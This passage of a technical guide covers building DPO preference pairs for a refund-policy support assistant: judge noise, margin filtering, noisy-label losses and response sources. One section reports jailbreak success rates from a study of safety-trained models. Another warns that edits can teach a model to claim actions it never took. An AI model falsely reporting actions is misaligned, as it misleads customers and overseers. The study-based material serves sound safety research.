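Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one did best, but this method also had the most responses to choose from, written by models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Four replies from one support assistant would differ far less. About two-thirds of the method's 11-point gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. On a test of following precise instructions, the trained model scored 1.6 points lower than it had before training.

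### Random scoring error

A judge that scores the same reply twice may give it a 3 and then a 4. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the difference between two scores then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and a pair with a true gap of $g$ comes out in the right order with probability

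$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the results are:

| True gap | One score per reply | Average of four scores per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 72% | 88% |
| 1 point | 88% | 99% |
| 2 points | 99% | over 99.9% |

Averaging four scores halves the error, which has the same effect on the ordering as doubling the true gap.

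A team sees only the measured gap, which is less reliable than a true gap of the same size because part of it is noise. If the true quality of replies to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the scoring noise has one of 0.6, then 64% of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality ($0.8^2$ out of $0.8^2 + 0.6^2$). A measured gap of 1 point then corresponds to a true gap of 0.64 on average, and the order is right 83% of the time. With a measured gap of 2 points, the order is right 97% of the time.

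Picking the highest and lowest of many scores also selects for this luck. The top reply is usually good, but its score probably also had a favourable error, and the opposite holds for the bottom reply. Even when all the replies are equally good, the highest and lowest scores differ by an average of 1.24 points among four replies and 2.45 among 30. When quality varies, as in the example above, the extremes of four replies have an average measured gap of 2.06 points and a true gap of 1.32. With sixteen replies, the figures are 3.53 and 2.26. The true gap grows with the number of replies, so the order is usually right, but the inflated gap causes harm when a team uses it as a filter or a weight.

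Pukdee and colleagues show a related effect in reward learning. When the chosen response is the best of $N$, the margins in the reward implied by the data grow linearly with $N$. A large margin may therefore reflect how many responses the team sampled.

Scoring each reply several times makes the measured gap more accurate and improves the choice of replies. If the judge scores each of the four replies four times, the average measured gap between the extremes falls from 2.06 to 1.76, while the true gap rises from 1.32 to 1.54. Picking the extremes from single scores and then rescoring only those two takes fewer judge calls. The new scores give a fair estimate of the gap because they weren't used to choose the pair. Repeats help only when their errors are independent. They add nothing if the judge returns the same score every time, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the scores share.

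### Ties and scales that move

Coarse scales produce many ties. When the judge in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments gave whole-number scores, 14.7% of response pairs tied on their average over four criteria. The researchers removed the ties by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that gives 60% to "4" and 40% to "5" produces a score of 4.4. These finer scores matched the dataset's existing preferences 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for whole numbers.

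Asking the judge to reason before scoring undid the benefit. The judge then put almost all its probability on a single digit, ties returned in 11.3% of pairs, and agreement fell to 73.5%. Finer scores can also differ slightly when two replies are equally good. A gap between 4.41 and 4.40 is a tie for practical purposes, and a team can drop the pair or have a person compare the two replies.

Scores from different versions of a rubric may not share a scale. Suppose the shop's old rubric gave a 5 for stating the refund period correctly, and the new one also requires the store-credit rule. A reply that scored 5 under the old rubric may be worse than one that scored 4 under the new one. Rescoring both replies under the current rubric solves this. Converting each version's scores to percentiles doesn't, because the rubrics reward different things and customers may have asked harder questions while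 one of them was in use. Replies also need rescoring when the judge model changes.

Scores can shift even under a fixed rubric. Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o score six replies side by side, one of which GPT-4o had written in advance. Over three rounds of training, the average score of those prewritten replies fell from 4.86 to 4.26 out of 6. Each round used different prompts, so harder questions may explain some of the fall. The other five replies came from the model in training and were improving, which may have made the prewritten ones look worse. If so, scores from different batches aren't comparable.

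### Averages that hide a factual error

By average score, replies A and B tie for first place, and C and D tie for last. Pairing the highest-scoring reply with the lowest could therefore select B over C and teach the assistant to prefer a friendly false promise to a curt correct answer. Averaging the four criteria halves the noise if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. But it also lets high scores for clarity and tone offset a low score for a mistake about the customer's money.

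One remedy is to build a separate pair for each criterion. A beats B on faithfulness, which is the preference the shop wants to teach. But B beats C by four points on tone, and training on that pair would teach the model B's incorrect 60-day rule along with its warmth. A tone pair is safe only if both replies have the facts right, as in A over C.

A weighted sum keeps a single ranking. For C to overtake B, faithfulness needs more than 2.5 times the weight of each other criterion. Clarity and tone can each differ by up to 4 points, so faithfulness needs more than 8 times the weight of each to guarantee that higher scores on them can't make up for a lost point of faithfulness. At that weight, random error in the faithfulness score decides most close comparisons.

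The third option is to require a pass on critical criteria, so that a reply that fails one can never be chosen. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this rule for models that explain how to repair faulty code. They accepted an explanation only if the repaired program passed every test and GPT-4's average score over seven criteria, such as conciseness and completeness, was at least 4.0. They rejected everything else and obtained 6,284 pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the share of beginners' problems solved at the first attempt by 2.4 percentage points, and a version with an added reward signal raised it by 5.7.

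For the refund assistant, the best of the three rules is to require a pass on faithfulness, then rank the passing replies by their average score. This allows pairs that prefer A to any other reply and C to B or D. The rule works best when the critical check is objective, like a unit test. When the pass depends on a judge's score, a reply near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance, so replies in that range are worth rescoring. Fang and colleagues' rule rejects correct repairs with dull explanations as well as broken repairs, and a pair doesn't record which fault it is meant to correct.

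### How often published pairs look wrong

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score both responses in every pair of five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. In HelpSteer, whose pairs come from average scores, most pairs had nearly equal rewards.

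Reward models make mistakes too, as InstructGPT's did, so some of the disagreements aren't labelling errors. But Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, so pairs whose responses are close in quality or ranked in the wrong order are probably common.

Removing the suspect pairs raised the average test score only slightly. The researchers kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model both preferred and scored highly. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. A Llama model trained on them averaged 54.2% over 14 tests, compared with 54.0% when trained on TuluDPO, but did worse at following instructions and writing code. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking questions by 20 percentage points. The average rose to 56.0% after the researchers added back 20,000 pairs, mostly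 mathematics and code with some information-seeking and reasoning questions.

A margin filter on support data could have the same side effect. If replies about damaged goods tend to score close together, a minimum margin will remove that topic from the file. Counting pairs by topic before and after filtering would show this.

### The dispute about margins

A large score margin makes the label more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the pair more useful. Melikidze and colleagues found that selection methods designed to find the best responses often paired two strong ones, and the resulting models gained only 1.6 to 2.3 points, less than models trained on random pairs. Two methods that selected pairs with a large predicted gap produced gains of 12.0 and 12.7 points while needing a judge's verdict on only two responses per prompt. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these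 pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones.

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum margin between paired replies, which were scored from 0 to 6. For each minimum, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all pairs above it and measured the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o. Before this training, the model's win rate was 31.7%.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average score of rejected replies | Win rate |
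|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Each row is a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The cap on training steps also limited how much the largest datasets could contribute. Still, training on 1,815 pairs worked about as well as training on 148,764. The rejected replies at a margin of 5 were very poor, so those pairs mostly contrast good answers with serious failures and rarely compare two decent replies.

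Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for keeping difficult pairs. They measure difficulty with the implicit reward gap, $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, which also appears in the DPO loss. This requires a model that has already been through preference training, because every pair has a gap of zero before training. A small gap means that training has done little to make the model favour the chosen response. DPO gives such pairs larger gradient weights, which is the theoretical argument for selecting them.

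Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and used them to train a different model. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset every time. But a random 10% came within about 1.3 points of them and also beat the full Skywork dataset. Much of the reduction was therefore possible because the datasets had more pairs than DPO needed. For reward models, the full dataset was better in three of four cases.

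This method also risks selecting mislabelled pairs. It ranks gaps by signed value, so pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label come first. If that model disagreed with 20–30% of labels, as the reward model in Djuhera and colleagues' audit did, the smallest-gap 10% would consist entirely of such pairs.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a training step on each of 5,000 pairs would help on a separate validation set, then trained two small models on the bottom, middle and top thirds. The middle third worked best, giving steady improvement. The bottom third made the models worse at ordering new pairs, and the top third led to overfitting. Pairs with small implicit gaps tended to have low estimates, which conflicts with Qi and colleagues' advice.

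The full estimate took about ten hours for one of these models, so the researchers replaced it with two faster measures, including the implicit gap. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range of both measures, which made up 50% to 64% of the data. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs beat its starting version 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% when trained on all the pairs and 64.3% when trained only on the discarded ones.

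They also found that a pair's usefulness depends on the model being trained. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate on one set of questions from 73.8% to 80.3%, but lowered a similar-sized Qwen model's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Qi and colleagues concluded that largely the same pairs are difficult for different models, because three different selecting models produced datasets of similar quality. However, their comparison used the same type of reward model each time, so it doesn't show that one selection suits every model.

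Distinguishing score margins from implicit gaps resolves part of the dispute, because a pair can be easy for the judge and hard for the model. In the pair A over B, A scores three points higher on faithfulness, but the assistant wrote B and may well assign it a much higher probability than A. A team can first keep only pairs with a margin large enough to trust the label, then use the model it intends to train to find the difficult pairs among them. It should compare the results with those from a random subset of the same size.

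Thresholds don't transfer well between datasets either. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a DPO variant that gives less weight to pairs whose gaps already exceed a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of gaps made a model repeat itself on a dataset with small gaps, while lowering it to the 95th percentile weakened results on a dataset with large ones.

### Losses for graded and noisy labels

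Instead of discarding doubtful pairs, a team can change the loss so that they count for less. Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain. With $z = \beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, a graded version uses a target probability $p$ that the chosen response is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graded}} = -p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

When $p = 1$, this is the DPO loss. For a lower $p$, the loss reaches its minimum at $\sigma(z) = p$, so training stops widening the log-ratio gap there. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap settles at about 16 for $p = 0.83$ and about 35 for $p = 0.97$. A tie can stay in the file with $p = 0.5$.

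Tsai and colleagues study a method that starts from this loss and computes $p$ from the score margin, as $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where the rewards are win rates between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, $p$ can't exceed 0.73, which is one reason the practical version keeps only large-margin pairs and treats them as certain. *iREPO* (2024) also computes the strength of a preference from the two scores.

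Raw rubric scores need calibration before they can serve as rewards in this formula. A 3-point gap on a 1–10 scale gives $p = 0.95$, but the equivalent gap on a 1–5 scale is 1.33 points and gives $p = 0.79$. A team can calibrate by asking people to compare a sample of pairs at each score gap, then using the share of their choices that agree with the scores as $p$ for that gap.

If a team knows only that some fraction $\varepsilon$ of its labels are reversed, it can set $p = 1 - \varepsilon$ for every pair, which is known as conservative DPO. Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains:

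$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random reversals, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It is ordinary DPO at $\varepsilon = 0$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information. However, unlike the graded loss, it has no minimum for an individual pair, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart even when the label is wrong.

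*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests training methods with 10% to 30% of the preference labels reversed, measuring each model's win rate against a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed to 34.5% with 30%. Its average across the noise levels was 40.7%, compared with 45.3% for robust DPO and 36.8% for conservative DPO, even though both corrections used the true reversal rate. The paper's own method, which concentrates its corrections on the pairs most likely to be reversed, had a win rate of 53% to 55% at every noise level.

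Scoring errors don't affect all pairs equally, so a single $\varepsilon$ fits evaluation data poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a reversed label varies from pair to pair. In the scoring example above, that chance is 17% for a measured gap of 1 point and 3% for a gap of 2 points.

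## Where the second response comes from

The 60-day reply in trace t-4821 has already failed, so it can serve as the rejected half of a pair. The team still needs a better reply to the same context, and it has four common ways to get one. For the kettle question, they might produce these replies:

| Source | Possible reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, sampled again | "The 30-day refund period has passed, but you can have store credit until day 90." | It may repeat the original mistake. |
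| A stronger model | "Thanks for reaching out! Your kettle arrived 40 days ago, which puts it just outside our 30-day refund window. The good news is that you can still get store credit until day 90." | It differs from the logged reply in style and length as well as in the rule. |
| A rewrite of the failed reply | "No. Unopened items qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, but you can have store credit until day 90." | It keeps any flaw that the rewriter didn't notice. |
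| A support agent's edit | "No refund after 30 days, I'm afraid, but I've added the store credit to your account." | It can describe things that the assistant didn't know or do. |

The rewrite gives the clearest contrast because it changes little besides whether the reply follows the rule, and the rewriter can use the judge's explanation to see what to fix. The agent's edit exists only where staff approve drafts before customers see them. In trace t-4821 the reply went straight to the customer, so the shop has no edit to use.

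### How many samples a pair takes

Sampling the assistant again is cheap, but it doesn't always produce a pair. If a reply to a given prompt passes the check with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include at least one pass and one fail with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The subtracted terms are the chance that every sample passes and the chance that every sample fails.

| Pass rate on the prompt | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
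|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

A log mixes easy and hard prompts, so estimating the yield of pairs from its average pass rate gives too high a figure. Suppose the assistant passes 98% of the time on nine-tenths of the prompts and 18% of the time on the rest. Its overall pass rate is 90%, but sampling four responses per prompt produces a pair for only 12% of prompts, and sampling sixteen produces one for 34%.

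A logged failure makes a preference pair easier to complete because the team needs only one passing sample to go with it. The chance of getting at least one pass in $n$ new samples is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. In the same mixed log, a single new sample passes for only 32% of the logged failures, far below the overall pass rate of 90%, because most failures come from the hard prompts. Four new samples include a pass for 63% of the logged failures, and sixteen for 97%.

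Large batches also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that fails 5% of good replies will report at least one failure in 56% of batches of sixteen good replies. When prompts are plentiful, small batches also use compute more efficiently. At a 90% pass rate, a team needs about 11 generations for each prompt that yields a pair if it draws two samples per prompt, and about 20 if it draws sixteen.

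### Choosing a pair from several samples

NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a minimal version of resampling. One model answers each prompt twice, once at a temperature of 0.9 and once at 0.3. The higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, so the two answers tend to differ. The same model then picks the more helpful and correct answer, and the program saves the prompt with its chosen and rejected responses.

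A support team would need to change parts of this recipe. The judge must pick a winner, so if both replies promise a refund within 60 days, one of them still becomes the chosen response. The high-temperature answer also always comes first, so a judge biased towards the first position would favour those answers. The prompt field should hold the full context, including the refund policy.

With more than two samples, the usual method is best-of-$N$, which pairs the highest-scoring of $N$ responses with either the lowest-scoring one or a random one. A larger $N$ widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but Pukdee and colleagues show that it also narrows the range of comparisons. Almost every chosen response is then excellent, and few pairs compare two middling responses. A reward model trained on such pairs can have trouble ranking ordinary responses.

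In their experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs from batches of sixteen was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs from batches of two. The large batches needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generations. The researchers therefore recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are cheap. Finding the best of sixteen responses through a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The paper gives a maximum of $\log_2 N$ comparisons for $N$ responses, or four for sixteen, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament. Large batches therefore save labelling work only if a person can quickly pick the best response from a list.

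Rejecting the worst response worked better than rejecting a random one when there were few pairs, and about as well when there were many. These results are for reward models, so they don't show which batch size is best for DPO.

### Why it matters who wrote the responses

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from another model, an older version or a person. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a response counts as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a tiny probability. This definition suits production logs, because a reply that version 7 of a model wrote may still be typical of version 8.

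If the assistant would almost never write the chosen response, training can bring a pair's DPO loss close to zero without changing what customers see. Suppose a stronger model's reply has a log-probability of −200 under the assistant. Training raises it to −150 and leaves the rejected reply's log-probability unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled gap is 5, and both the loss and the pair's gradient weight fall to about 0.007. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even though the assistant is still extremely unlikely to write the stronger model's reply.

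*P$^2$-DPO* concludes that a model can't learn responses that the reference model would never generate. Language models give every text some probability, so in practice learning such responses is difficult but not impossible. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), which studies training a small model on a larger one's logged answers, proposes fine-tuning the small model on good answers first, so that the chosen responses are already likely when DPO begins.

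Old logs also may not contain the current model's mistakes. If version 8 no longer promises 60 days but now omits store credit, pairs built from version 7's failures correct the old error and not the new one. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. Their proof treats each response separately, but training a real model changes the probabilities of similar texts together. In one of their experiments, a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of a reply similar in meaning to the chosen one.

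Such side effects aren't always helpful. When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs at once, the probability of many chosen responses fell. A team should therefore track the log-probability of its chosen responses during training, as well as the loss.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that old data can even reinforce the earlier model's undesirable behaviors. One remedy is to collect new samples after each round of training. Online DPO collects them at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version in which a reward model scores several new responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a preference pair.

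The experimental case for on-policy data is weaker than the theory suggests. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt. They paired the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score, as the rejected one. They then did the same with responses from a different, 3-billion-parameter model. Training on seven languages together raised language test scores by an average of about 0.4 points with the model's own responses and 0.2 with the other model's. Both gains are small, and the other model was also weaker, so the difference may not be due to the responses being on-policy. In their one test of online DPO, on Danish, it did no better than training on a fixed dataset, though it used only 16 responses per prompt.

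### When the source gives the answer away

Mixing sources within a pair creates a more serious problem. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, the policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

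With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. If a stronger model writes every chosen response and the assistant writes every rejected one, the ratio of these two frequencies measures how much a response resembles the stronger model's writing. If the stronger model opens with "Thanks for reaching out!" more often than the assistant does, that opening would raise a response's weight even if the response got the refund rule wrong.

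In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for safety. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only where the pairs came from. Then they tried to make each model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
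|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own, by reward-model score | Worst of the model's own | 14% |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Dataset's original, preferred by people | Dataset's original | 26% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% |

The first two rows are a fairer test of the source than the last two, because a reward model picked the responses in both. The difference between them is 8 percentage points. The last two rows are weaker evidence against asking a better model for the chosen reply than they seem, because those pairs also had no quality check. The researchers assumed that the stronger model's response was safer.

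Other evidence also suggests that the models learned to recognise the source of a response. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Differences in length, formatting and relevance didn't explain the result. For one model trained on pairs of human-preferred and self-generated responses, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching relevance.

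All the sources gave similar scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a team that looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

A support team can also use the classifier as an easy check on its own file. If the classifier can identify the chosen reply without being given the question or the policy, the pairs probably contain a cue that has nothing to do with refunds. Having the same model rewrite both replies in one style may remove some cues, but the length and formatting results suggest that others will remain. Taking both replies from the assistant is safer whenever it can produce a good one.

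### How good the chosen response has to be

If the assistant can't produce an excellent reply, it may still produce a mediocre one that is better than the logged failure. Researchers disagree about how useful such a pair is.

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five levels by reward-model score, then varied one half of the pair at a time. Their starting model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%, and training on the best responses against the worst raised it to 36.5%. The other combinations gave these win rates:

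| Quality of the varied response | Varied response is chosen, over the worst | Varied response is rejected, under the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |

A better chosen response also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they held the average gap at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and cut the gap from 3.5 to 1.9 points, the win rate fell only from 33.0% to 31.6%.

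In the same study, DPO did nearly the same thing as fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses were fixed and the current model kept writing new rejected ones. The win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning. A shop with thousands of reliable agent-written replies could therefore get much of the benefit from fine-tuning alone.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairs of weak responses can improve a model if the difference between them is consistent. Every chosen response came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with no judge comparing them. Tuning a Tülu model on these pairs raised its average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The same model scored 63.0 when tuned on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and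 ratings from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o later judged the weak pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

Imitating weak responses has the opposite effect. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chosen responses from weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised it to 64.5. The model can learn how to improve from the difference between the paired responses, even beyond the quality of the better one.

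The model can also follow that direction much too far. One Llama model normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81 per answer, with almost every word a new heading. A shop that prefers slightly warm replies to curt ones could get a gushing assistant in the same way.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response's quality matters until it reaches roughly the level of the model being trained. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much weaker than Tülu, added only 2.1 points. Some of the low-quality chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' tests may also have been below that level. The results also depend on the test used. Pan and colleagues' largest differences are on AlpacaEval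 2, while scores on school maths problems varied by only about 2 to 3 points.

Training on pairs that differ in quality can still make a model worse. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the benefit grew with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 1–5 scale, then levelled off. But pairing the largest model with the next two sizes down made Tülu worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers because both responses were much better than its own.

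A mediocre chosen reply may be good enough for matters of tone, but not for the refund rule. "You have 45 days" is closer to the policy than "you have 60 days", but training on a pair that prefers it can make the model more likely to give a false promise. The team should keep requiring every chosen reply to pass the faithfulness check.

### Logged failures against fresh answers

The training method *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs using logged responses that dissatisfied users as the rejected half. The current model writes a new response to each prompt, which becomes the chosen half without being judged. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new chosen responses to the same prompts.

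They tested it with two Qwen models on WildFeedback's chat logs. Each model first trained on 491 pairs in which a revised answer had satisfied the user. They then compared DRIFT with two other methods that also generate new responses in each round:

- SPIN prefers a logged response that satisfied the user to a fresh one.
- IterDPO takes both responses from the current model. Only the chosen one is written with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve in view.

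The table shows scores after two rounds with about 4,000 examples each. WildBench is a test built from difficult requests by real users.

| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0% | 30.9% |
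| IterDPO | 48.9 | 56.6 | 40.1% | 47.3% |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5% | 43.5% |

DRIFT did best on WildBench. With all of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied responses, the smaller model scored 51.7 and the larger one 58.3, and over five rounds the smaller model peaked at 52.5. On AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT's advantage disappeared after adjusting for length, and both models scored slightly below the versions trained on the 491 pairs alone. Some of its higher raw win rate probably came from longer answers.

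It is also unclear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed. The logged responses came from ChatGPT and the fresh ones from Qwen, so a response's source always predicted its label. In a second experiment, the rejected responses came from UltraFeedback, where no user had complained, and DRIFT still scored 50.3 and 59.3 on WildBench. A test that used randomly selected ChatGPT responses as the rejected ones would help separate the effect of dissatisfaction from the effect of the source.

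DRIFT also depends on the fresh response being better than the logged one, but its procedure doesn't check this. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes the fresh response is better by some minimum amount in at least a certain share of cases. In the mixed support log described above, a fresh sample would pass only 32% of the time on a prompt with a logged failure. In the other 68% of pairs, the response marked as preferred would also be a failure.

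In their experiments, the prompt for the fresh response usually included the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. For the kettle question, the complaint contains the correct rule, so the new reply would probably get the 30-day limit right. Results were similar without these additions. A support team can remove most of the uncertainty about fresh replies by having its existing judge check each one and resampling those that fail.

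### Learning from edits

When a support agent corrects a draft before sending it, the record can provide three kinds of training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the edited version as a demonstration to imitate and as the chosen response in a pair with the draft. It also scores the draft by the number of words or word-pieces the user changed, relative to the draft's length, with fewer changes counting as better.

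An edit isn't a side-by-side vote, so it takes an extra assumption to fit it into the Bradley–Terry model. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user who sees the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume a balance condition:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the usual penalised objective, where the reward is the negative of the expected editing cost $c(x,y)$. If $\pi^*$ gives one reply three times the probability of another, users must change the worse into the better three times as often as the reverse. If some agents change "Hi" to "Hello" and others change it back equally often, the two greetings are equally good.

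The same two texts can appear in a log in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. The first has probability $A = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x,y)$. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ in this product gives the probability of the second, $B$. When a log contains both texts, the probability that $y'$ is the edited version is therefore

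$$P(y' \succ y\mid x) = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Substituting the balance condition and the formula for the best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{-c/\beta}$, gives

$$P(y' \succ y\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $-c/\beta$ as the reward, which justifies using DPO on edits.

Support agents can break the balance condition through ordinary edits. An agent who adds "I've issued the credit" is reporting an action, and a model trained on that edit may claim to have done things it hasn't. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how serious the mistake was. Adding a friendly greeting changes more text than correcting "60 days" to "30 days".

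Misra and colleagues tested the approach on summaries and emails, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant. A larger language model simulated the user and edited drafts to suit hidden preferences, such as a brief style or bullet points. A "strong" user applied every preference in each edit, and a "weak" one applied only some. All the tests used the strong user, so the columns below differ only in which user edited the training data. Lower costs are better, and a cost can exceed 1 when the edits are longer than the draft.

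| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edit over draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning worked much better on complete edits than on partial ones, because it trains the model to copy whatever the user left unfixed. DPO handled partial edits better, but for summaries with the strong user it did worse than no training. Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries but barely improved emails with the weak user. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with fine-tuning, also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repeated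 text.

The last method runs all three trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the fewest changes. It wasn't the best in any column, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning on the editing cost, because their version was hard to implement.

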